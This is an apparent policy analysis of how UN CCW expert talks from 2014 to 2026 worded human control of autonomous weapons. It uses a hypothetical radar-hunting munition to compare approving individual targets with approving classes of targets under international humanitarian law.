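# How UN expert talks worded human control of autonomous weapons, 2014–2024

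## How the expert group agrees its texts, and what a human can approve

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. States have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Almost every delegation accepts that humans must keep some role in the use of such weapons. Delegations still disagree about what that role is, and much of the dispute has been over single words such as "control", "judgement" and "interaction". The practical question behind these words is whether a human must approve each target or can approve a kind of target and let the weapon find examples of it.

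### The convention and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It consists of a framework treaty and five protocols on particular types of weapon, and it is based on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing Robert in den Bosch gave in 2025 as chair of the talks.

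The first meetings, from 2014 to 2016, were informal, and delegations mostly used them to exchange views. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE, here the expert group), which began work in 2017. The parties set the expert group's mandate, and it must report back to them. Its 2023 mandate was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something voluntary.

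Consensus means that a text passes only if no party objects. UNA-UK, a British association that follows UN affairs, described a session where most states wanted to start negotiating a treaty but states with advanced militaries stopped them. Five states (Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States) opposed even a political declaration. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others similarly blocked progress towards binding rules at the Sixth Review Conference. At the next review conference, in November 2026, Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The parties settled for a weaker mandate to elaborate, again by consensus, an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

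Delegations can use the same veto on single sentences. After the expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing (transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). So when a phrase disappears between drafts, we can safely infer that somebody objected to it, but not that most states did.

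Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, present the case for accepting the expert group's consensus rule. The UN General Assembly can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, but an agreement on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the large military powers, and the expert group is one of the few places where those powers still discuss arms control.

None of the texts this process produces is binding. The expert group's reports contain conclusions to which no party objected. A conference of the parties may endorse a report, which adds political weight but no treaty obligation. Principles annexed to a report, such as the Guiding Principles of 2019, have the same standing as the report. A Chair's draft ranks lower because nobody has agreed to it. The "rolling text" that in den Bosch began as Chair in 2024 is one such draft, and he called it his "best guess"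 at what the elements might look like. A new protocol to the CCW would bind the states that joined it, and many states want one.

These texts still matter because each mandate requires the group to build on its earlier conclusions. But all the obligations the texts mention come from international humanitarian law, which already binds armed forces.

### One munition, three launches

The Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, illustrates what a human can approve. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes how it works in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, following the manufacturer's account. Before launch, the crew programs it to fly to a set area, without needing to know where any radar is. There it circles and searches for radar emissions, compares the signature of each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match. If the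 radar stops transmitting before impact, the munition breaks off the attack.

Suppose an army launches a munition of this type for two hours over an area of 20 by 20 km. It might do so in any of these situations:

- Case A: the crew has found one enemy radar and chosen it as the target.
- Case B: the crew has located a battery of four radars and sends the munition against those four.
- Case C: the crew has located nothing. It sends the munition against any hostile air-defence radar in the area that matches a stored profile.

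Case A is individual approval, in which a human decides which specific person or object the weapon will strike before it uses force. Case B is also individual approval, though less clearly, because the crew has examined and accepted each of the four radars and the munition selects only which of them to hit. Case C is class approval, in which a human decides what kind of target the weapon may strike and the weapon selects the specific targets.

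The hardware may be identical in all three cases, which differ in how much the crew knew and decided before launch. Sari points out that a homing missile fired at one known radar becomes something like case C once the crew widens its settings to let the seeker attack any radar of that type within a search area.

The June 2026 version of the rolling text drew the line in the same place. It excluded a weapon from the definition of LAWS if the personnel responsible for the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets", but not if they fixed only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Cases A and B would therefore fall outside the definition and case C inside it. If the crew knows that a certain battery is somewhere in the 400 square kilometres but not where, the wording does not settle whether the crew has determined a specific group or a set of potential targets.

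Class approval depends on a target profile, which Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, defined in a discussion paper of August 2019 as the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. A commander directs an ordinary artillery shell at a "where and when", whereas a weapon with a profile applies force to a "what". The profile may not match the intended target. An anti-personnel mine set to explode under more than 10 kg will do so whether a soldier, a civilian or an object supplies the weight. In case C, the crew intends to hit hostile air-defence radars but has released the munition against every emitter in the area whose signal fits the library. How closely those two sets match depends on the library and on what else is transmitting nearby.

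### Does IHL demand individual approval?

The most relevant rule is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under this rule, anyone who plans or orders an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection. This verification duty is also customary law, so it binds states outside the treaty. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. The states that negotiated the protocol rejected a stricter draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. An attacker who makes every feasible check but is still mistaken has not broken this rule.

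The article does not say what the checks are. Sari divides them into four: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, characterising the target in law, and "individuation", which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which the other three checks relate. Applied to the radar example, the work falls out like this:

| Part of the duty | Cases A and B | Case C |
|---|---|---|
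| Gathering information | Crew, before launch | Crew for the class of radar; munition for the particular emitter |
| Assessing reliability | Crew, before launch | Crew sets how close a match must be; munition applies the threshold |
| Legal characterisation | Crew, for each radar | Crew, for hostile air-defence radars as a class |
| Individuation | Crew, before launch | Munition, in flight |

The lawyers disagree about the last row. A few hold that the law reserves the whole task for humans. Sari quotes Richard Moyes, who later wrote the Article 36 paper on profiles, as arguing in 2016 that a machine cannot attack a military objective unless a human applies legal judgement to that specific objective at that time. Taken literally, this makes individual approval a legal requirement and case C unlawful, however empty the area. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reach a similar result because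 they argue that machines cannot exercise the discretion the law calls for. Most states do not share this view, and neither does the organisation whose opinion on IHL carries the most weight in the expert group.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out its position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It first published the paper in October 2025 and dates the current version December 2025. The paper starts from the premise that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. An autonomous weapon by definition acts without human intervention once it is active, so humans must make that assessment by the time it is activated. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that began at activation. It compares this with the CCW's rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers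 lay the mine.

This puts a heavy burden on the crew in case C. Because it does not know which radar the munition will find, it has to assess every strike that could happen anywhere in the area during the two hours, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes in that time. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the operation's duration, area and scale, on the situation (no civilians or civilian objects present), and on the type of target. The weapon should attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. An air-defence radar is unlikely to change its legal status within two hours, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict. Within such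 limits it accepts class approval, and it discusses without objection a force that sends loitering weapons against enemy radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system.

Sari thinks activation is the wrong moment. Article 57 speaks of "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular objects. Someone who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives still doesn't know whether the object a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. He finds the same reading in military manuals and case law. In *Dragomir Milošević*, for example, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones they fell in and looked at specific incidents instead. If verification applies to the specific object, then in case C nobody can complete it at launch, because there is no specific object yet, and the munition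 carries out the rest of the duty in flight.

Sari draws several objections to the ICRC from this. One concerns the line between technical tasks, which the ICRC lets machines perform, and determinations of lawfulness, which it does not. He argues that a munition that collects signals and matches them to a set level of confidence is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, which are parts of a legal duty. The ICRC's paper answers this, at least in outline. It reserves to humans both the determination of lawfulness and the judgement whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with IHL. The matching can then remain a machine task, provided that a human has judged it adequate for the particular area and enemy. This is closer to Sari's position than his criticism suggests, because he too has humans characterise the class, build the library and fix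 the threshold.

He also argues that the ICRC's premise leads to a conclusion the ICRC rejects. If humans must make every legal determination before activation, and a particular target can only be singled out afterwards, no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law. The ICRC's text offers a different judgement, in which the crew vouches for everything that could trigger a strike rather than for one radar. If every emitter that fits the library in that area during those two hours is a hostile radar, then so is the one the munition hits. The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion is reliable only if the crew is right about every emitter. The ICRC's limits are therefore essential, because without the limit on target types, or with an area three times as large, the crew would be vouching for things it cannot know.

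In a shorter version of the argument, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari accuses the ICRC of inconsistency because it rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance and wants attackers to keep collecting information during an attack. Sari reasons that if the attack begins when the weapon is activated, and the weapon selects its own targets, only the machine can collect that information afterwards. The first half of the charge omits that the ICRC's paper excepts from its objection, "to some extent", objects that are military by nature, with radars among its examples. The ICRC also asks for human supervision and the means to deactivate the weapon in time, so a person could collect at least some of the information. However, a supervisor's ability to call off the munition does not mean that the supervisor has approved the radar it is diving on, and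 the ICRC's paper does not claim that it does.

For radars, the disagreement between Sari and the ICRC matters little. The Harpy confirms its target by detecting a hostile emission, the same feature that puts the target in the class, and Sari says this requires no separate judgement about what the object is. The disagreement matters more for a weapon such as the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. Sari would let a machine carry out all of the verification if it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. The ICRC would not, and it would limit such a weapon to objects that are military by nature. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained that restriction, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)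 asked for its return.

So neither of the two main answers makes individual approval a general requirement of IHL. Under both, the word "feasible" may make it a requirement in a particular attack. Sari would expect the crew to use a reconnaissance drone if it could first locate the battery, turning case C into case B, and give a more certain result, other things being equal. He adds that the delay may be too great a disadvantage. The ICRC says the attacker may have to choose a different weapon if that would let a human intervene before the strike and reduce the harm to civilians.

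Proportionality is harder for both. IHL forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose the radar in case C turns out to stand beside a block of flats. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the harm until the weapon has selected its target. He sees three ways to comply after launch: return the decision to a human, which is slow; have the machine weigh the harm, which is beyond current systems; or program it to break off whenever civilians or their property are at risk, which makes it much less useful. A munition that senses only radar emissions cannot detect the flats, so it cannot show them to a human or break off because of them. For this weapon, the workable safeguard is to launch it only over areas where the crew has good reason to believe there are no civilians, as the ICRC asks.

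## 2014 to 2019: from "meaningful human control" to "human-machine interaction"

Delegations at the first informal meeting, in May 2014, already had two phrases for the human role. The older one comes from *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, which required designers to build autonomous systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept the phrase when it reissued the directive as *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). The weapon's design has to leave room for judgement, but how much, and about what, depends on the case. The 2012 directive also covered guided munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets", so its drafters had weapons like the radar munition of case C in mind.

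The other phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from *Killer Robots*, a 2013 paper by Article 36 on British policy. The British government had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered this lawful if the system properly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. It asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", with at least three conditions. Operators and planners must have adequate information, including why any specific object has been identified as a target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry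 out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

In IHL, an attack is a unit of military action that can include many targets. Article 36 accepted this in 2013, and Richard Moyes explained it in a background paper for the 2016 meeting, Article 36 (2016). Requiring control over individual attacks is therefore looser than requiring approval of each target. Case B easily meets the requirement, as one attack on four radars. Case C is harder because it seems to depend on whether "hostile air-defence radars in these 400 square kilometres" is specific enough to count as an objective, and Moyes gave no threshold. He wrote that the law requires human judgement on the specific military objective at the time, which is the argument Sari quotes, but added that he did not read existing law as a very narrow constraint on autonomous weapons. He also described a machine programmed to strike the heat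 patterns of armoured vehicles as carrying out a process that the commander anticipates when assessing the attack. He worried mainly that armed forces would stretch the word "attack" as weapons search for longer and over wider areas, until one legal judgement covers a whole operation.

The United States, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), gave several reasons for rejecting the word "control". It argued that states interpret the word differently, and that IHL treaties require distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, with control at most a means to those ends. Taking control away from people can also serve their purposes better, as when a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The United States also argued that an operator who presses a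 button by reflex to approve whatever the weapon recommends may have full control but exercises hardly any judgement. Moyes had also objected to this kind of operator, but he used the example to argue for "meaningful human control", because in his view pressing "fire" at a computer's prompt, without understanding, is not control in any substantive sense.

The bigger difference is in the adjectives. The United States explained that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every context, and that less human involvement is sometimes better, for example when a ship's defences have to hit an incoming missile. Moyes preferred "meaningful" because it is general and does not vary with context, though he conceded that any adjective stays vague until states define the elements of control. Unlike the American phrase, the campaigners' phrase implies a minimum level of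 human control, but it does not define that level.

### What the informal meetings recorded

The records of the three informal meetings carry less weight than the expert group's later reports. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chair reported on his or her own responsibility under the 2015 mandate. UNODA says the chair again reported in a personal capacity in 2016, although that meeting could also agree recommendations by consensus.

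Delegations from 87 countries attended the 2014 meeting. The chair's draft report, which Article 36 quoted in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2014), recorded that many speakers saw meaningful human control as a helpful way to approach autonomy, while others wanted to study the idea further. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland argued strongly for human control over individual attacks. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, saw an emerging consensus in the chair's report, which was optimistic, since the report attributed support only to "many" speakers. SIPRI noted that France and the United States thought it premature even to define the weapons. Lawyers disagreed too. Matthew Waxman, a former Bush administration official who spoke at the meeting, said that many states considered existing law a robust framework, according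 to the Arms Control Association, while Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that new legal concepts would be necessary.

In 2015 Austria submitted a paper on meaningful human control, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting*. Denmark also supported the phrase. A year later the ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) found broad agreement among government experts that humans must retain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but less clarity beyond that. This wording makes the agreement look wider than it was, because it joins "appropriate", the American adjective, to "control", a noun the Americans did not accept.

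The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, told delegates in September 2016 that it was important to hear views on "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force". The phrase was a quotation, apparently from the recommendations of the April meeting. If so, the first wording that delegations agreed on contained neither "control" nor "judgement". Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* reported that the expert group, at its first session in November 2017, concluded that IHL applies fully to all weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them.

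### 2018: ten principles and six stages

The expert group adopted ten "possible guiding principles" in August 2018. Two of them, in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), directly concern the human role. Under the first, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this over the weapon's entire life cycle. Under the second, armed forces must operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. Neither principle requires anyone to approve a target, so a commander can be responsible for a strike on a radar that nobody on their side had located. The phrase "human control" appears in the group's conclusions only in lists of what some delegations had proposed.

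The term is much more common in the summary that the Chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, attached as an annex on his own responsibility. He wrote that many delegations thought human control was necessary for compliance with IHL, particularly control over a weapon's critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), while some saw difficulties with the notion. He also listed four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns in use, which could be combined into 192 different phrases.

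The group avoided choosing among them by listing "touch points", the stages at which humans deal with a weapon:

- political direction before development
- research and development
- testing, evaluation and certification
- deployment, training, and command and control
- use and abort
- assessment after use

The argument for such a list is sound, since a crew can call off a munition only if the engineers provided a way to do so, and in case C the library of signatures that determines what the munition will hit exists long before launch. Before the April session, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) also asked states to identify "touchpoints" through which humans could exercise the necessary control. Some delegations argued that no single touch point could describe the whole human role, and that spreading control over the stages would not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies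 at every stage.

But on this list, selecting a target is only part of one stage out of six. In both case A and case C, a government decides to buy the munition, engineers build it, lawyers review it, instructors train the crew and analysts inspect the wreckage. The cases differ only in the mission orders and the launch, because somebody knows of a particular radar only in case A. A government can therefore describe human involvement truthfully and at length without addressing who picks the target. Article 36 made a similar complaint about British and Australian papers in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), where it argued that they buried the issue in bureaucratic mechanisms.

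The agreed text contains little on use itself. Human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon" if compliance with IHL requires it, and only as far as possible or feasible. Gill's summary records stronger views, that humans should take the concrete decisions on the "when and where" of force and should be able to override the weapon at least while it selects and engages targets. Even the first of these views omits the "what", which a target profile leaves to the weapon.

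Delegations also heard about four real weapons. One was an anti-tank artillery system in which humans control only the choice of target area. Its warhead holds two munitions that scan a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. Nobody can abort the attack after release, but the munitions destroy themselves if they detect no target. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. This is class approval, but each scan covers about 0.03 square kilometres, compared with 400 square kilometres in case C.

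Governments disagreed sharply about what to do next. In April, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating new law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The list of stages did not commit either group to a course of action.

### The American case for intent

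In its August 2018 paper, the United States argued that the key issue is whether the machine carries out the intentions of commanders and operators. It proposed to guard against an "unintended engagement", in which force damages people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, through realistic testing, trained personnel and an interface that people can readily understand. The United States pointed out that HARM anti-radar missiles and SMArt 155 artillery shells already sense categories of targets and guide themselves to them. It argued that this does not delegate a decision to the machine, because people have decided what to strike and the sensors help carry out that decision. It acknowledged that its directive deliberately permits weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting.

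By this test, the munition in case C does what the crew intended if it dives on a hostile radar, even one that nobody knew was there. A strike on a civilian transmitter with a similar signal would be an unintended engagement.

This works well as a test for errors, but it does not limit how broad an intention may be. A weapon could work as intended when ordered to destroy the radars in one valley, or every radar in a country over a month. The second is the kind of expansion that Moyes feared. The directive's one restriction is a time limit, though the commander decides how long it is. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time that fits the commander's intentions, or else stop or seek further human input. The Americans gave the example of a ceasefire between authorisation and strike, which could make even an attack on an authorised target unintended.

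### Principle (c), phrase by phrase

Most states still used "human control" in 2019, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Australia and the United States remained critical of the term. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom proposed compromise terms, including human supervision, involvement and authority. The US delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the final report, despite criticism from Brazil, Costa Rica and others. The group adopted "human-machine interaction" as the overarching term, with "elements of control and judgement" under it.

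The group also dropped "possible" from the title of the guiding principles and added an eleventh, principle (c). Under it, human-machine interaction should ensure that the potential use of autonomous weapons complies with international law, and states should consider a range of factors when deciding what interaction is needed. The CCW parties adopted all eleven principles that November.

"Human-machine interaction" covers almost any dealings between a person and a weapon. An engineer who loads the signature library interacts with the munition, and so does a crew member who picks out one radar. Under the principle, the interaction "may take various forms". Approving each target, setting a profile, or watching a screen with a hand on the abort switch would all qualify, but none is required. The interaction may also take place at "various stages" of the weapon's life cycle, which includes the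 stages on the 2018 list, but it does not have to take place when the weapon is used.

Under principle (c), human-machine interaction "should ensure" compliance with the law, which is weaker wording than the "must" in the principles on responsibility and accountability. For verification, the law requires doing everything feasible. Principle (c) therefore adds nothing to the verification duty, and it leaves unresolved the disagreement between Sari and the ICRC over who must perform that duty and when.

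The phrase "quality and extent" is the closest the text comes to "meaningful", because it implies that the mere presence of a human may not be enough. But states only have to consider factors, and the text sets no minimum. The sentence is close to the American account of "appropriate", in which the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation.

One of the factors is the "operational context", which Article 36 found useful because it implies that at least some of the interaction should happen when people can consider that context, so work in the laboratory alone would not be enough. However, the context could be a specific operation or merely the fact that a navy will use the weapon at sea. The other factor is the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon "as a whole", whereas campaigners had wanted to focus on the functions of selecting and attacking targets.

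Article 36 judged principle (c) a useful addition, chiefly because it ties human-machine interaction to legal compliance, but "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Austria, Brazil and Mexico held that ethics, as well as law, requires direct human agency in decisions to use force. Principle (c) mentions only law.

France and Germany argued that it was time to put the expert group's findings into practice, and that the eleven principles could form the basis of a political declaration and perhaps later a code of conduct. They then promoted the principles through the Alliance for Multilateralism, whose declaration had them attached. Article 36 remarked that this let the two governments claim to have delivered the political declaration they had promised, without changing the principles' content. The content was indeed unchanged, but the declaration also encouraged states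 to elaborate and expand the principles.

Cases A and B satisfy principle (c) on any reading, provided the attack is otherwise lawful. For case C, a government could argue that the interaction consisted of compiling the library, choosing the area, setting the two-hour limit and launching. If the area is empty desert and the library is reliable, both of the named factors support the launch. Near a town, both factors count against launching because the munition cannot detect civilians. The crew might then have to locate the radar before launching, or not launch at all.

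So the principle can weigh against a particular launch, but it leaves open whether the crew must know of the radar beforehand and whether anyone must be able to call off the munition. It also does not limit the size of the area, the length of the search or the breadth of the class. Moyes, the ICRC and Sari could all accept its wording and still disagree about case C. The United States gave its own reading in *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), which included, among the uses of autonomous functions, selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

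## 2020 to 2023: limits on types of targets, time and area

By the end of 2019 governments had agreed that people should interact with autonomous weapons, but not on what anyone has to do before such a weapon strikes. In 2020 the expert group's Chair asked governments to comment in writing on how they would put the eleven guiding principles into practice. The American reply shows that the principles did not settle what people have to do.

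The same year, SIPRI and the ICRC jointly proposed a more practical scheme. Armed forces can control a weapon through its parameters, the environment in which they use it, and human supervision while it operates. In case C, where the crew sends a munition against any hostile air-defence radar in 400 square kilometres, the parameters are the library of signatures, the two-hour limit and the boundaries of the search area. The crew can control the environment by choosing empty desert or keeping civilians away. The crew supervises the attack if it has a data link and can call off the dive.

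Limits on types of targets, time and area suited a group that needs consensus, because a government that rejects "human control" as a legal standard can still accept that a munition should stop searching after, for example, two hours. Its armed forces probably set such limits already.

Agreement still took three years. The expert group ended its 2020 work in April 2021 without a substantive report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. However, the Chair's summary offered a possible basis for consensus, in which a human operator or commander would exercise judgement over the operational context through constraints on the weapon, the parameters of its use, and the interaction between human and weapon. This is close to what SIPRI and the ICRC had proposed, except that people would judge the environment rather than control it.

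The group met three more times in 2021 and could not agree on any conclusions. Its brief 2022 report stated that the humans responsible for planning and conducting attacks must comply with IHL. That requirement applies to attacks with any weapon and gives the crew in case C no guidance. The report also listed the options that delegations had put forward, from a binding treaty to no further legal measures.

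### The proposals of 2023

UNODA lists six working papers for the 2023 sessions. Fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a complete draft protocol to the CCW, and Pakistan proposed a separate legal instrument. Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted draft articles containing "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of" IHL. Austria and Palestine also sent proposals. Russia described its armed forces' concepts for weapons with artificial intelligence.

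Many delegations favoured a "two-tier" approach, in which states ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will saw agreement building around it, though not unanimity (Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*). Delegations disagreed about what the first tier should ban. Some of the written proposals would have banned weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, and weapons that target humans directly. The seven states also included prohibitions and regulations in their draft articles, but they based both on existing law, and a ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL does not outlaw any weapon that was previously lawful.

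On 6 May 2023, the Chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, circulated the GGE on LAWS's draft *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). The draft described the weapons as those that, once activated, identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention. It ruled out weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and controlled as IHL requires. It also listed measures that a weapon's development and deployment "must include", though only "where appropriate". Some limited targets, time and area, and another required the weapon to be sufficiently predictable, understandable and traceable. Users also had to be able to interrupt the weapon where feasible.

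A group of 52 states supported the draft and others called it a minimum, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023). Delegations then rewrote it in informal meetings from Thursday evening until about 1 a.m. on Saturday. On Friday, Russia insisted that observers leave. Stop Killer Robots blames heavily armed states for removing content from the draft. This is consistent with the positions those states had taken in public, but there is no public record of who deleted which words.

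### The text the states adopted

The final report says control over these weapons is "needed" to comply with international law, in particular with distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. That sentence does not attach "human" to "control", and neither does the French edition, the expert group's *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023). The May draft had mentioned only "human-machine interaction" at this point in the text, so "control", which the United States had resisted in 2019, was added in the closed meetings, but without "human". Delegations were still arguing over "human" in 2026, when Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to link it to both "judgment" and "control".

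The next paragraph obliges states to ensure compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. It then lists what they should do "when necessary":

- "limit the types of targets that the system can engage"
- restrict how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates
- give human operators appropriate training and instructions

The final text dropped the draft's characterization, along with the requirement of predictability and the ability to interrupt. It weakened the list of measures by changing "must" to "should", but made it stricter in another respect. The draft had called for measures to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" the types of targets. The final text kept only "limit", which is more demanding because almost any design choice affects the types of targets in some way.

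Most of the criticism concerned the qualifier. Stop Killer Robots argued that the paragraph lets states decide whether they need any limits, and so arguably weakens what the law already requires. Acheson complained of caveats that turn commitments into suggestions. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) describes the limits as the only significant content of the report, but also as "weakly formulated scraps".

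The criticism that the paragraph weakens the law is only partly right. Because the paragraph opens with the duty to comply, "when necessary" most naturally means "when necessary for compliance", and a state that reads it this way cannot leave out a limit that IHL requires in a particular attack. A non-binding report also cannot reduce a treaty obligation. But each state judges for itself whether a limit is necessary, and even when it finds that one is, the text says only that it "should" apply it, which is too weak if the law requires the limit.

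The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) argues for the report, with reservations, and describes it as a first structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations that could form the basis for new international rules. The ICRC regards the limits as measures users must take to comply with IHL, and notes that military practice already generally reflects them. It wants states to make the categories more specific. It criticises the prohibition, under which states must not use these weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance" with IHL. That wording gives no guidance on which weapons are incapable, and arguably does not cover a weapon that is unlawful only in some circumstances.

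Article 36 suspected, perhaps rightly, that Russia, China, India and the United States did not block the list because a session with no result would have pushed other states to negotiate elsewhere. The list remained in use after the session. When Robert in den Bosch presented a revised draft on 3 September 2026, he described its measures as essentially in line with the 2023 language, with clarifications to make them operational. By then, the Chair's drafts had included some form of the phrase "types of targets" for more than three years.

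### A limit on types leaves the choice of target to the weapon

A limit on types of targets restricts what kind of thing a weapon may strike. Under this class approval, a person approves a type of target, such as radars, and the weapon still selects which radar to strike. The limit matters most when nobody has approved a specific target.

In case A, the crew has already chosen one radar. Restricting the munition to that model is still sensible, because a munition that strays is then less likely to strike something else. But the restriction only protects the crew's decision. The same is true of the four radars in case B.

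In case C, restricting the type of target is the same as deciding what to attack. The crew approves "hostile air-defence radars", and the library of signatures defines what the munition will detect as one. If the crew also sets a two-hour limit and draws a boundary, it has followed every item on the 2023 list that concerns the weapon, even if it does not know of any particular radar.

The limits on time and area restrict how many unknown objects the crew has to vouch for. If the crew shrinks the search area to a hilltop where only one radar could stand, approving a class of targets is almost the same as approving each target, but this isn't true of a search area of 400 square kilometres. The 2023 report contains no figures, so even a boundary around a whole province would count as a limit on geographical scope.

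The list also does not restrict which types of target a state may choose. A state that chose "persons carrying rifles" would still have limited the types. Acheson objected that the list left out the widely supported call to ban weapons that target human beings.

### The same list in later drafts

In the rolling text, in den Bosch made the limits part of a longer set of measures to ensure human judgement and control. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, counts types of targets, duration and geographical scope as parts of the "scale of the operation", and adds the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. A separate item would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects". By the last session, in September 2026, both additions were gone. All the versions below keep the limits on types, time and area.

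| Version | Wording of the duty | Number of engagements | Restriction to military objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's draft, May 2023 | "must include", "where appropriate" | No | No |
| Final report, May 2023 | "should", "when necessary" | No | No |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "should ensure", "inter alia" | Yes | Yes |
| Chair's suggestions, September 2026 | "include inter alia", "can limit" | No | No |

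The number of engagements matters little for a single munition that destroys itself when it strikes. But if the army in case C launches twenty of them, the possible strikes rise from one to twenty while the target type, the two-hour limit and the area stay the same. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC all wanted the number of engagements restored. Norway accepted that "scale" already covers it, but argued that capping the number of engagements allowed before someone must reauthorise the weapon is a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. Reauthorisation would bring a person back into the decision during the attack, though that person might still approve only another five strikes on the same class of target.

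The effect of the restriction to "military objects" depends on what the phrase means. Under IHL, an object can be a "military objective" by its nature, location, purpose or use, so a civilian house becomes one while a general commands from it. If "military objects" means anything that is a military objective at the time, the restriction repeats the rule against attacking civilian objects. If it means objects that are military by nature, the house could not be a target. The ICRC reads the phrase the second way, and its working paper of August 2026 cited the December text and a May 2025 version as precedent for restoring an explicit restriction to "military objectives by nature".

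The ICRC again argues that an object that is a military objective only because of its use, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning, may be civilian by the time the weapon strikes. A weapon that identifies the bus by its shape cannot detect the change. The ICRC claims only that the restriction significantly lowers this risk.

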